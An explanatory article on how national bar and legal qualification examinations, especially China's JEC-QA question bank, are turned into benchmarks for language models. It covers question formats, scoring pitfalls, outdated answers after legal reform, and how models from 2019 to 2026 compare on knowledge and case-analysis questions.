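# National legal qualification examinations as benchmarks for language models

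## What legal qualification examinations are and how they become benchmarks

A legal qualification examination is a state or professional test that a person must pass to practise law or to become a judge or prosecutor. Governments and bar associations set these examinations for people, but researchers also use them to test language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies. The researchers collect past questions into a fixed set, called a benchmark, then give the questions to the models and count the correct answers.

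Legal qualification examinations lead to different professions in different countries. China's examination opens the way to work as a lawyer, judge or prosecutor, and about 860,000 people registered for its first stage in 2023, according to Xinhua's *China's 2024 legal professional exam to open for application* (2024). Until 1983 China did not require even its judges to know any law, as Ahl recounts in *Advancing the Rule of Law through Education* (2006). Later the courts and prosecutors' offices ran internal examinations for recruits while the Ministry of Justice examined lawyers, and the authorities did not create a single examination for all three professions until 2001. Japan also has a single examination for judges, prosecutors and attorneys. Under Article 1 of Japanese Law Translation's *Bar Examination Act* (1949), it is meant to judge whether candidates have the learning those professions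 require and the practical ability to use it. In Korea, Taiwan, Greece and the United States, the bar examination admits people to practise as lawyers.

Most candidates have already spent years studying law. For 2026, China's Ministry of Justice admits people with a full-time bachelor's degree in law, people who added a master's in law to another degree, and people with another degree and three years of legal work. The ministry's notice, *2026年国家统一法律职业资格考试公告* (Legal Daily, 2026), makes exceptions for those who enrolled under older rules and for residents of certain regions. Greek candidates are law graduates, and Korean candidates come from law school. Supervised practice often comes later. In Japan, the third paragraph of the Act's Article 1 (Japanese Law Translation) links the examination to both graduate law school and the training of legal apprentices. Ahl wrote that in China future lawyers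 also needed one year of practical work, while future judges and prosecutors also had to pass the civil service examination. Examiners can therefore leave some of what a written paper tests badly to the degree or the apprenticeship, but a language model that takes the examination has completed neither.

### The formats

The simplest format is the single-answer question, which has several options but only one correct answer. A Chinese example appears in *2019 国家统一法律职业资格考试客观卷一真题与解析(考生回忆版)* (2021), an exam paper that candidates reconstructed from memory. In it, a man sets out to steal fishing nets. A fisherman who knows of the plan lends him a boat, and the nets turn out to be the fisherman's own. Candidates choose among four statements: both men completed a theft, both only attempted one, the thief completed it while the fisherman attempted it, or the thief completed it while the fisherman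 only prepared it.

A multiple-answer question has one or more correct options, and a candidate earns the marks only by choosing exactly the correct set. Suppose a question names four members of a gang and asks which are guilty of robbery. If the correct answers are the first, second and fourth, a candidate who picks only the first and second gets no marks. Four options allow fifteen different selections, so a blind guess has a one in fifteen chance of being right, compared with one in four for a single-answer question. Each of China's two choice papers has 50 single-answer questions worth one mark and 50 multiple-answer questions worth two, so two thirds of the marks depend on the all-or-nothing rule.

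Japanese examiners mostly use sets of true/false statements. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) includes a translated question with three statements on equality under the law, which candidates must judge by the Supreme Court's precedents. Eight numbered options cover every combination of true and false. All three statements are false, so the correct answer is option 8.

An essay question gives the candidate a set of facts to analyse in writing. *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) includes a short case from the Greek examination. Antonis went to his dermatologist to have skin tags removed, and the dermatologist's assistant burned his face by applying pure acetic acid from a mislabelled bottle. The candidate is asked who is liable. A good answer is that the assistant is liable for her own negligence under Article 914 of the Civil Code and the dermatologist is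 liable as her employer under Article 922. US students learn to write such answers in the order of issue, rule, application and conclusion, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade open legal answers.

A practical drafting paper gives candidates a file of documents instead of a neat summary of the facts. They might receive a loan agreement, bank statements and letters from both sides, and have to draft the complaint that opens the lawsuit. Korea has a "record-based" paper of this kind alongside its multiple-choice and case papers. Pusan National University's *2026학년도 제1차 법학전문대학원 졸업시험 시행 공고* (2026) describes a law school final examination with the same three formats, which gives an idea of the proportions. In public law, students have 70 minutes for 40 multiple-choice questions, two hours for two case questions and two hours for one record-based question.

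| Country | Choice questions | Written questions |
|---|---|---|
| China | Single-answer and multiple-answer | Case analysis, legal documents, essays |
| Japan | Mostly sets of true/false statements | Essays |
| Korea | Single-answer, five options | Case questions; drafting from a file |
| Taiwan | Multiple-choice first stage | Essays in the second stage |
| Greece | None | Questions on a set of facts |
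| United States | Multiple-choice | Essays; drafting from a file |

The US entry describes the Uniform Bar Examination, which most states have used. Its successor, the NextGen examination, lasts nine hours over three sessions, and a few jurisdictions planned to start giving it in July 2026, according to a bar tutor's guide, *The Structure of the NextGen UBE* (2026).

Countries also differ on whether candidates may look up the law. China's multiple-choice papers are closed-book, but candidates can read the statutes on screen during the four-hour written paper. Greek candidates may consult the legal codes and must cite the articles they rely on.

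### From paper to benchmark

Japan's Ministry of Justice publishes its past exam papers. Cao and colleagues downloaded the multiple-choice papers for 2015 to 2024, converted the PDFs into structured files, ran scripts to catch common errors and corrected others by hand. They dropped 52 questions that they could not recast as true or false, 46 of them on the Penal Code. They then split each remaining question into separate statements and added the context each statement needs, such as the subject, the instruction and any case description that several statements share. After checking the statements against the answer key, they had 3,464, more than half of them on the Civil Code.

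Splitting the questions into separate statements changes what a score means. A candidate who misjudges one of three statements picks the wrong option on the real exam, but a model that makes the same mistake on the benchmark still gets two of three items right. If a model judged 80 per cent of statements correctly and its errors fell at random, it would get only about 51 per cent of three-statement questions entirely right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

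Chinese questions are harder to obtain. Since the 2018 reform, the authorities have published neither the questions nor the reference answers, according to a successful candidate's account in the Taiwan Bar Association's *大陸律師考試及執業經驗分享（四）* (2022). Candidates reconstruct the questions from memory, like the one about the fishing nets, and training companies supply the answers, so researchers who use this material have no official key. The same question may also appear on several sites in slightly different words. Researchers have to find and remove these duplicates because a repeated question counts twice in the score, and if one copy is in the training examples and the other in the test, the model has already seen the answer.

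The next step is to write the prompt, the text that the model receives. Cao and colleagues instruct each model, in Japanese, to reply with only a 1 if the statement is correct and only a 0 if it is incorrect. They run the whole set twice, once with no examples and once with four solved examples before each question. A program then extracts the answer and compares it with the key. In this experiment, any reply other than a bare 1 or 0 counts as an answer of 0, so a model that correctly answers 1 but adds an explanation gets no credit.

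Most choice benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Cao and colleagues instead use the F1 score, which is not equivalent to a percentage mark on an examination. It is calculated as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the statements marked true that are true, and recall (R) is the share of the true statements that the model marks as true. In their set, 47.6 per cent of the statements are true. A program that answered "true" every time would have a precision of 0.476 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 of about 0.645 without knowing any law. A program that answered "false" every time would score zero.

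Researchers also have to decide what the model may consult. In a closed-book test, it answers only from what it learned in training. With retrieval, a search program looks through a collection of legal texts and gives the model the passages it finds. Chlapanis and colleagues wanted to imitate the Greek examination, which is open-book, but decided against retrieval because human candidates have no such search tool, the search may miss the article that decides the question, and a fair test would need many different search settings. Instead, they supply whole chapters of the codes, which contain the right articles among many others. The chapters for an average question total about 62,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model still has to pick out the right article but, unlike a human candidate, does not have to find the right chapter.

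A model's training data may already contain the questions or answers from public exam papers, which researchers call contamination. A high score may then reflect memory of the paper. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore keep their 22 questions from 2024 apart as a semi-private test, although the original exam papers remain available to anyone.

Someone has to grade written answers, because no answer key can list every acceptable text. The grader may be a lawyer or another language model, called an LLM judge, and usually checks the answer against a list of points called a rubric. Human graders can disagree widely. Nagl cites a German practice examination in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts using the model solution. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. The difficulty of grading helps explain why so many benchmarks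 use only the multiple-choice questions.

### What a score can stand for

Some researchers write their own legal questions, but examination papers provide questions that experts have already written. Where the authorities publish an answer key, it also determines which answers count as correct. Expert authorship does not guarantee quality, though. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) calls for stricter review of draft questions and a check on their suitability after each sitting in its study of the Korean bar examination, *Studies on Legal Foundations & Policy II* (2025).

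National exams also test national law in the national language, which a translated American benchmark cannot do. Before Cao and colleagues built their dataset, the few public Japanese legal datasets mostly covered the Civil Code and barely covered the Penal Code or the Constitution.

Human pass marks provide a comparison for a model's score. Candidates in China needed 180 of 300 marks on the 2025 choice papers, according to Legal Daily's *2026年国家统一法律职业资格考试公告相关政策规定问答* (2026). Japan's threshold in 2026 was 99 of 175, and 3,068 of the 3,822 candidates with marked papers reached the required standard, according to the Ministry of Justice's *令和８年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果* (2026). Japanese candidates must also score at least 40 per cent in each subject, so someone with 19 of 50 in constitutional law fails whatever the total. In 2026, 315 people fell below that minimum in at least one subject. A model that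 scores 120 on the choice paper has still not passed the Japanese bar examination, because candidates who pass that paper are then assessed on their essays, which took up three of the four examination days in 2026, according to the ministry's *令和８年司法試験の施行* (2026).

Two terms from educational testing help distinguish such claims. The construct is the ability a test is meant to measure, and validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation or use of the score. If a model correctly answers 85 of 100 multiple-choice questions on tenancy law, and the questions are sound and new to it, the score supports the claim that it knows the rules tested, but not that it can advise a tenant. A tenant may leave out important facts or have no copy of the lease, and the adviser has to ask for what is missing, identify which rule matters and explain the risk of going to court. The multiple-choice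 paper includes none of that work, so the larger claim needs other evidence. Even for human candidates, researchers have had to study separately whether bar results predict good lawyering.

The conclusions a score can support depend largely on the question format. Cao and colleagues chose the Japanese choice paper because it tests legal knowledge more than its application, but the Act also requires practical ability. Choice questions can involve application too, as in the fishing nets example, and the best-known Chinese question bank therefore separates questions about legal concepts from questions about cases. Essay questions differ in whether they name the legal issue or leave the candidate to find it. KLRI considers questions that do not name the issue a better test of whether a student can find it in the facts, but recommends a mixture because answers to questions that name the issue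 are easier to grade objectively.

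## The Chinese question bank that separated knowledge from case analysis

JEC-QA is a bank of 26,365 multiple-choice questions for China's legal qualification examination. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2019) built it to test how well the question-answering programs of the time could reason about law. They labelled every question as knowledge-driven (KD) or case-analysis (CA) so that researchers could score the two types separately.

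### How the researchers built it

Zhong and colleagues collected 2,700 questions from the national papers of 2009 to 2017 and 30,371 practice exercises from websites. They then removed 6,706 duplicates, about a fifth of the total. The national questions therefore make up at most about a tenth of the bank, and the rest are exercises that candidates use to prepare.

A website can publish an exercise without checking that it is as hard as a real exam question or that its answer could be defended if a candidate challenged it. A model's JEC-QA score therefore mostly measures performance on preparation material, and is not directly comparable to the 180 marks out of 300 that candidates needed in 2025.

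Every question has four options. The bank has 13,341 single-answer questions and 13,024 multiple-answer questions, where only the exact set of correct options counts.

Zhong and colleagues also assembled a library of 79,433 paragraphs for programs to search. It contains 3,382 legal provisions and an official-syllabus guidebook with 15 topics and 215 chapters, which they converted to electronic text by hand to avoid scanning errors. They say the library covers all the knowledge the examination requires, so they could treat a wrong answer as a failure either to find the right paragraph or to reason from it.

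### The two types of question

KD questions are about the definition or interpretation of a legal concept or rule. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, candidates must say which of four things count as "property" in civil law: a trademark, a star in the sky, gold teeth or fish in a pond. The correct answer is only the fish. Property in this sense is usually explained as a physical thing, outside the human body, that people can control. A trademark is not physical, nobody can control a star, and gold teeth become part of the body once fitted.

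A case analysis (CA) question gives facts and asks for the legal result. In the example, Alice owes Bob 3,000 yuan and offers to pay him with 10,000 yuan in counterfeit notes, which he accepts. Alice has committed the crime of selling counterfeit money. The tempting answer is the crime of using counterfeit money, but it is wrong because that crime requires passing the notes off as real, and Bob knew they were fake.

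The counterfeit question also shows why the types overlap. Answering it reliably requires knowing how the law defines the two crimes, so it tests knowledge as well as application. If a model picks "using", a reader can't tell from the score whether it had the definition wrong or knew the definition but misread the deal between Alice and Bob. The same is true of CA questions in general, because each one requires knowing the rule to apply.

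Some questions about concepts also contain facts. One asks who is the "principal offender" in a group crime, and an option describes a gang leader who orders several robberies but never takes part. The candidate has to know the definition (the person who leads, organises or carries out the main part of the crime) and decide whether the gang leader fits it. Another asks when a company must call an extraordinary meeting of its shareholders. It must do so when its losses reach a third of its capital, and an option describes a company with capital of 12 million yuan and losses of 5 million. A third of 12 million is 4 million, so the company must call the meeting. Both questions ask what a rule means, but a candidate has to apply the rule to answer them, so a person labelling them could reasonably choose either knowledge or case analysis.

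### A thief on his sixteenth birthday

Zhong and colleagues use one case to illustrate multi-hop reasoning, in which one step's result is needed for the next. Bob was born on February 27, 1987. On February 27, 2003, he steals 5,000 yuan in cash, a laptop worth 13,000 yuan and some jewellery from Alice. Catherine sees him as he climbs back over the wall. To get away, he stabs her in the heart and kills her. The answer options are robbery, theft, intentional homicide and no crime, and more than one may be correct.

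1. **Bob's age.** The theft happens on his sixteenth birthday, so he seems to be 16. But under the rule for calculating age, a person reaches an age on the day after the birthday. In law, Bob is still 15.
2. **Theft.** People aged 14 or 15 are not criminally liable for theft, so that option is wrong, however much he took.
3. **Robbery.** A thief who uses violence to escape can be guilty of robbery, which makes this option attractive. The passage supplied with the question excludes robbery for anyone under 16. That is too broad as a statement of Chinese law, which does hold 14- and 15-year-olds liable for ordinary robbery, but it gives the right result for a theft that turns violent during the escape.
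4. **Homicide.** Liability for intentional killing starts at a younger age, so Bob is guilty of it. The option that he committed no crime is therefore wrong.

The only correct answer is intentional homicide. If Bob had broken in one day later, he would legally have been 16, and his age would not have ruled out robbery or theft.

Each step is easy on its own, but a candidate who gets the first one wrong will apply the wrong rules to everything after it. Most of the 2019 programs chose all four options, even though three say Bob is guilty of a crime and the fourth says he is guilty of none. According to Zhong and colleagues, the programs could match each crime to words in the story (he stole, he used violence, he killed) but could not use Bob's age to eliminate any of them.

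### What kinds of reasoning the questions need

Zhong and colleagues sorted questions by five types of reasoning. Word matching means finding an option that closely repeats a passage. For instance, the candidate must pick a form of state compensation, and a passage lists monetary awards as one. Concept understanding means recognising that a description fits a legal term, as with the gang leader. Numerical analysis means doing arithmetic, as with the company's losses. Multi-paragraph reading means combining several passages, and multi-hop reasoning means combining several logical steps.

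| Type of reasoning | KD questions (%) | CA questions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word matching | 65.9 | 23.9 |
| Concept understanding | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| Numerical analysis | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| Multi-paragraph reading | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 8.3 | 66.2 |

One question can need several types, so each column adds up to more than 100 per cent. On average, a KD question needs about 1.3 types and a CA question about 1.8. The percentages come from a sample of the bank. Zhong and colleagues do not give the sample's size, but the percentages are consistent with 132 KD questions and 201 CA questions.

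Multi-hop reasoning is eight times as common in CA questions as in KD questions, but the two labels are a poor substitute for labelling the reasoning directly. About a third of CA questions need no multi-hop reasoning, and about a third of KD questions need something other than word matching. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can reason in several steps would do better to use the multi-hop questions of both types than the CA score.

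*How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), a survey of artificial intelligence in law, includes a question that shows how the types combine. The candidate must decide which crime two people commit when they bring more than 1.5 million yuan of counterfeit currency into China. One passage gives a sentence of three years for transporting counterfeit money, and another gives seven years for smuggling it. A third explains that a single act can amount to several crimes, and a fourth that the court should then convict for the more serious one. The candidate has to combine all four to recognise that the act is both crimes, compare the sentences, and choose smuggling.

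### How people scored

Zhong and colleagues tested people with no legal experience and people in legal professions. On all knowledge-driven questions, laypeople scored 71.1 per cent and professionals 77.5 per cent, a gap of about 6 points. On all case-analysis questions, laypeople scored 58.0 per cent and professionals 84.7 per cent, a gap of about 27 points.

The human participants read the same passages that a search program had found for the models, up to 18 for each option or 72 for each question. A layperson who had never heard of state compensation could look for the option that appeared in a passage, which is enough to answer many KD questions. The 6-point gap therefore measures the advantage of legal training when everyone has the reference material. Candidates sit China's multiple-choice papers closed-book, and under those conditions laypeople would probably do much worse on KD questions.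 The results therefore don't show that legal training adds little knowledge and mostly teaches skill in applying it.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the 27-point gap between laypeople and professionals mainly to the search for passages. They checked the results by hand and found that the search had retrieved every relevant passage for 59.6 per cent of KD questions but only 38.8 per cent of CA questions. When a rule was missing from the passages, a professional might remember it, while a layperson had to guess. On this view, much of the professionals' advantage on CA questions comes from knowledge, although the label suggests it comes from analysis.

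Professionals may also be better at working through the facts. Comparing the groups on only the CA questions where the search found everything would help separate the two explanations. Skill in applying the law would be the better explanation if the gap stayed near 27 points, and the missing rules would be if it shrank to 6. Zhong and colleagues do not report human scores for those questions separately.

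The human test was probably small as well. The published percentages are consistent with 95 answers from laypeople and 143 from professionals. If those counts are right, each gap has a margin of error of about 16 points. The 27-point gap is then clearly above zero, but the 6-point gap could easily be chance. The difference between the two gaps, about 20 points, is also slightly smaller than its margin of error. Later researchers often quote the human scores as a fixed standard for models, but the scores are too imprecise for that.

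### What a guess is worth

A random guess is right 25 per cent of the time on a single-answer question and 6.7 per cent of the time (one in 15) on a multiple-answer question. Multiple-answer questions make up 53 per cent of KD questions (5,158 of 9,761) and 47 per cent of CA questions (7,866 of 16,604). Someone who guessed every answer, knowing which questions had a single answer, would therefore expect to score 15.3 per cent on KD questions and 16.3 per cent on CA questions.

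The one-point difference hardly matters for a program that guesses, but it grows as a program gets better at single-answer questions. A program that correctly answers 45 per cent of single-answer questions and 10 per cent of multiple-answer questions, whether KD or CA, would score 26.5 per cent overall on KD and 28.4 per cent on CA. It would seem about two points better at analysing cases, even though it is equally good at both types. The simplest way to avoid this distortion is to compare the two types on single-answer questions alone.

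Counting only single-answer questions changes little for the human scores. Professionals beat laypeople by 3.7 points on knowledge-driven (KD) questions and by 24.3 points on case-analysis (CA) questions.

### How the 2019 programs scored

Zhong and colleagues set aside a random 20 per cent of the bank and used it to test seven programs, which were much more limited than today's language models. One was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each program took a question, its options and the retrieved passages, and scored every possible answer. The two strongest, Co-matching and Multi-Matching, compared the wording of the passages with that of the question and the options.

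| Accuracy (%) | KD, single-answer | KD, all | CA, single-answer | CA, all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blind guess | 25.0 | 15.3 | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| BERT | 38.1 | 21.1 | 38.9 | 23.7 |
| Co-matching | 39.6 | 25.4 | 48.9 | 28.6 |
| Multi-Matching | 42.0 | 23.6 | 46.2 | 29.1 |
| Laypeople | 76.9 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| Legal professionals | 80.6 | 77.5 | 86.8 | 84.7 |

The best scores were about 25 per cent on all KD questions and about 29 per cent on all CA questions. These programs did better than guessing but far worse than laypeople who had read the same passages. Later language models score much higher on this bank.

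Most of the programs did better on case-analysis questions than on knowledge questions, although case-analysis questions need multi-hop reasoning far more often. The mix of single-answer and multiple-answer questions could account for about half of the difference between the best scores on the two types. It cannot explain all of it, because six of the seven programs also did better on case analysis when the researchers counted only single-answer questions. On those, Co-matching scored 9 points higher on case analysis than on knowledge.

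Zhong and colleagues explain this by saying that CA questions tend to involve familiar concepts, such as robbery, theft and murder, while KD questions often ask about terms that rarely appear in a program's training data. This is plausible, but they did not measure how common or difficult the concepts were. Another possible reason is that the bank has 70 per cent more CA questions than KD questions, so a program trained on both has many more CA examples to learn from.

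The lead was also inconsistent. In their 2020 survey, Zhong and colleagues tested four programs, including new runs of BERT and Co-matching, and concluded that almost all models were better at cases than at knowledge. But Co-matching's lead on all questions had fallen from 3.2 points to 0.1, and a program called HAF did worse on CA questions than on KD questions (19.8 against 21.4 per cent). The survey counts 28,641 questions in the bank, not 26,365, so the two sets of results may not come from the same data. With scores this close to chance, a difference of two or three points between question types is weak evidence about legal ability.

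### Was the search to blame?

The programs might have scored low because the search failed to retrieve the rules they needed. For each option, a classifier first picked the two most likely legal topics out of 15, and the correct topic was among them 88.6 per cent of the time. The search engine then retrieved six paragraphs from each topic and six more from the legal provisions.

The researchers hand-labelled the search results for 377 randomly chosen questions. The search had found all the relevant paragraphs for 45.7 per cent of them, only some for 35.8 per cent, and none for 18.5 per cent. The programs therefore received more than half of the questions without all the evidence.

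Zhong and colleagues found that Co-matching answered about 32 per cent of questions correctly when the search had found all the evidence needed, and about 30 per cent when it had found nothing relevant. If the program had been using the passages to reason, complete evidence should have helped it much more. It also did almost equally well on word-matching questions (31.9 per cent) and multi-hop questions (30.3 per cent), although the answer to a word-matching question is often printed in a passage. Co-matching was probably relying on patterns in the wording of questions and options.

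In a second test, on single-answer KD questions, the researchers varied how many paragraphs the search fetched from each source. Co-matching scored 30.1 per cent with one paragraph, 37.9 with three, 39.6 with six, and 40.7 with 12, 18 or 24. Zhong and colleagues concluded that poor reasoning, not poor retrieval, held the programs back.

The first test supports that conclusion better than the second. Fetching more paragraphs with the same search does not help if the search uses the wrong words. In the birthday case, a search for "theft" and "stabbed" may never find the rule on calculating age, however many paragraphs it returns. The second test used only KD questions, for which the search worked best, so it is weak evidence about CA questions, where the search missed at least one relevant paragraph 61 per cent of the time.

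### Answers that the law has overtaken

When Zhong and colleagues released the bank in 2019, its oldest national questions were already about ten years old. In 2021, China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law, the Property Law and the Succession Law, so some of the bank's answers are probably now wrong.

The Civil Code changed who inherits in some cases. Suppose a man dies without a will and leaves no spouse, children, parents or grandparents. One of his brothers is alive, and the other died earlier, leaving a daughter. Under Article 11 of the old Succession Law, only the descendants of a dead child could inherit in the child's place, so the surviving brother took everything. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* that Article 1128 of the Civil Code extends this right to the children of a dead brother or sister.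 The niece now takes her father's share.

Suppose a woman signs a notarised will that leaves her flat to her daughter, and later writes another by hand that leaves it to her son. Under the old rules, a handwritten will could not override a notarised one, so the daughter got the flat. Notarised wills no longer have priority and the latest valid will prevails, according to a lawyer quoted in Xinmin Weekly (2024). The son now gets the flat, but a model that gave this answer would be marked wrong if the question bank still used the old one.

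Many other changes do not affect the answers. *《民法典》继承编的主要变化与适用简析*, a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Global Law Office (2020), shows that the Code adopted an existing court rule on the order of deaths when relatives die in the same accident. The result is the same, but a candidate would now cite a different source. The Code also replaced a list of what an estate includes with a general definition. A house and savings are still part of the estate, but a question about what the statute lists no longer makes sense.

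Criminal law also changed in December 2020, when an amendment made children of 12 and 13 liable for some killings and some very serious injuries, if the circumstances are especially bad and the country's highest prosecution office approves the case. Li Chuan (2021) describes these conditions in *从刑罚论视角看刑事责任年龄的修正根据与适用*. The answer to the birthday case stands because Bob was 15, but a similar question about a boy of 13 might now have a different answer.

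Whether an old answer is still right can depend on the date of the facts, because courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events happened. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a criminal case from 2010 in which the 2009 and 2023 versions of the article on probation lead to opposite results. A CA question that dates its facts, as the birthday case does, may therefore keep its old answer. A KD question usually asks what the law is without giving a date, so a change in the law is more likely to make its answer wrong. Outdated answers could lower a model's KD score more than its CA score, and the difference would look like a weakness in legal knowledge.

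This problem especially affects recent models because they tend to apply newer law. Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil judgments and asked which provisions applied. All nine scored above 70 per cent when the Civil Code governed the case and below 25 per cent when an older statute did. The models had learned the older statutes, because when shown the text of a provision, they could say whether it came from the Code or an earlier law at least 88 per cent of the time. On an undated inheritance question from 2012, such a model would probably apply the Civil Code and be marked wrong for an answer that is correct today. A model that had memorised the question bank during training would get it right.

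One remedy is to tell the model the date. Fan and colleagues add the year of publication to the examination questions they use. Huang and colleagues found that reminding Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to consider when the events took place raised its score on old-law cases from about 14 to about 50 per cent. But the records in JEC-QA have no field for the year, so someone would first have to trace each question to its source or have a lawyer check each answer. Cao and colleagues warn of the same problem in their Japanese bank, where the answers do not change when the law does.

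Other benchmarks have copied questions from JEC-QA and may have copied its outdated answers too. AGIEval, a Microsoft collection of examinations written for people, includes a set of JEC-QA's case-analysis questions. The copy on Hugging Face, *agieval-jec-qa-ca*, has 999 of them.

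## How language models score on the two Chinese question types

The programs of 2019 mostly did better on case-analysis (CA) questions than on knowledge-driven (KD) ones. Large language models do better on KD questions, and they score far higher overall. In a comparison from February 2026, the strongest model correctly answered 69 per cent of KD questions and 61 per cent of CA questions, while the best programs of 2019 scored about 25 and 29 per cent.

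### GPT-4 in 2023

A Microsoft team unconnected with the makers of JEC-QA ran an early test. In *AGIEval*, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) gave three OpenAI models the first 1,000 questions of each type from JEC-QA's training set, because the official test questions were not public. The models had no legal texts to consult.

GPT-4 scored 33.4 per cent on KD questions and 31.1 per cent on CA questions. When the prompt included five solved examples, it scored 41.3 and 37.4 per cent. Random guessing would score about 15 or 16 per cent across the whole question bank. With 1,000 questions of each type, chance alone can produce a gap of about four points, so neither of GPT-4's gaps is firm evidence of a difference. However, KD scores were higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which covered three models and four ways of prompting each.

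Zhong, Cui and colleagues compare these scores with those of people they label "average" and "top" test takers. These were the laypeople and legal professionals from the JEC-QA study, who read retrieved passages while they answered. GPT-4 scored far below both groups, but that doesn't show how it would have ranked among real candidates.

### Memorising, understanding and applying

Later benchmarks reused the same questions under new labels. *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sorts 20 legal tasks into three levels, taken from a scheme that teachers use to order learning goals. Memorising means recalling legal concepts, articles and facts. Understanding means interpreting a legal text, for example by finding what the two sides of a lawsuit disagree about. Applying means using the law to resolve a case. *LawBench* puts the KD questions from JEC-QA under memorising, along with a task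 in which the model recites a statute article. It puts the CA questions under applying and uses no JEC-QA questions for understanding.

*LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024) groups its tasks into six levels, three of which include a set of 500 examination questions. The memorisation set contains randomly chosen KD questions from JEC-QA, the logic inference set contains multi-step questions from the national examination, and the generation set contains open-ended questions from the same examination. GPT-4 scored 34.0 per cent on the KD questions and 33.2 per cent on the multi-step ones.

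"Memorising" is a poor label for KD questions, because some of them, like the one about the gang leader, also require the candidate to apply a definition. Under the same heading, LexEval has a purer test of memory, in which the model is given an article number and must choose the matching text from four options. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on both tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max matched 99.3 per cent of articles to their texts but answered only 57.4 per cent of the KD questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 96.0 and 59.6 per cent.

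Fei and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks involve more than one ability and say they sorted each task by the main ability it involves. This is a reasonable way to organise a benchmark, but a reader who sees a low "memorisation" score could wrongly conclude that the model has not learned the statutes.

### Scores in 2026

Li, Chen and colleagues built the three LegalOne models by giving Alibaba's Qwen3 base models extra legal training. They compared the three with 12 general models on JEC-QA. The sizes in the model names are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

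| Model | KD (%) | CA (%) | KD lead (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 69.5 | 61.2 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.9 | 61.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.2 | 59.0 | 6.2 |
| LegalOne-8B | 63.2 | 61.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 62.0 | 54.2 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 57.8 | 3.1 |
| LegalOne-4B | 58.4 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 56.9 | 49.1 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.6 | 45.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4 | 40.8 | 7.7 |
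| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 38.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.0 | 37.3 | 4.7 |
| LegalOne-1.7B | 41.9 | 40.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.0 | 25.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5 | 27.5 | 1.9 |

The leads are calculated from unrounded scores. All 15 models did better on KD questions, by an average of about 6 points. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so the table doesn't show what the strongest models can do now.

Li, Chen and colleagues also tested models on LexEval's open-ended examination questions, which are closer to China's written paper. LexEval originally scored each answer by how much of its wording matched a reference answer in the same order. On that measure, GPT-4 got 13.6 out of 100 and the much smaller Qwen-14B-Chat got 19.1, a gap that probably reflects phrasing more than legal knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues instead used Qwen3-235B as an LLM judge. GPT-4o got 61.0, GPT-5 got 77.7 and Qwen3-235B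 got the highest score, 81.0, but a version of the same model had graded its answers. The scores are also not on the examination's scale, so they don't show whether any of these models would pass.

### Why the order reversed

The newer tests may have used easier KD questions. The 2019 programs answered a random fifth of the bank, and GPT-4 answered the first 1,000 questions of each type. The LegalOne report does not specify which questions it used. If the KD questions in a set are easy, every model will do better on them, so the agreement among 15 models is weaker evidence than it looks.

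LexEval's multi-step questions were chosen separately from JEC-QA's CA set, so they provide a partial check on the KD lead. Fourteen of the 15 models scored lower on them than on LexEval's KD questions, and the average gap across all 15 was about 4 points. The KD lead therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of case questions. But both sets of KD questions come from JEC-QA, and they could be easy for today's models. Outdated answers are unlikely to explain the lead, since they probably lower KD scores more than CA scores.

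The marking of multiple-answer questions probably doesn't explain the KD lead either. These questions are harder and more common in the KD set, which puts KD scores at a slight disadvantage. If the LegalOne test used the bank's usual mix and required the exact set of options, correcting for this would slightly widen the KD lead. Li, Chen and colleagues do not give their marking rule or separate scores for the two formats, so nobody can make that correction from the published figures.

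Prompting changes the size of the gap. In AGIEval, adding five examples widened GPT-4's KD lead from 2.3 to 3.9 points. Also asking it to reason step by step lowered both scores, to 40.4 per cent on KD and 34.7 per cent on CA, and widened the lead to 5.7 points. The worked explanations in those examples may partly explain the lower scores, because ChatGPT wrote them after seeing the answers. ChatGPT itself scored 0.9 points higher on CA than on KD with no examples, but 2.5 points higher on KD with five.

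Scores also depend on the rest of the test set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.9 per cent on KD questions in the JEC-QA test but 57.6 per cent on LexEval's sample of KD questions, although the same team ran both tests. DeepSeek-v3.2 rose from 54.6 to 57.6 per cent. Differences between the samples may explain some of this, but R1's ten-point drop is larger than any KD lead in the table, so a gap of two or three points from a single set-up is not worth interpreting.

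The set-up changed even more between 2019 and 2023. The 2019 programs were trained on JEC-QA itself, where most questions are CA questions, and they used retrieved passages. GPT-4 was given at most five examples and no passages. The extra training on CA questions may have helped the 2019 programs, and GPT-4's lack of it could explain part of the reversal without any change in how well programs reason about law.

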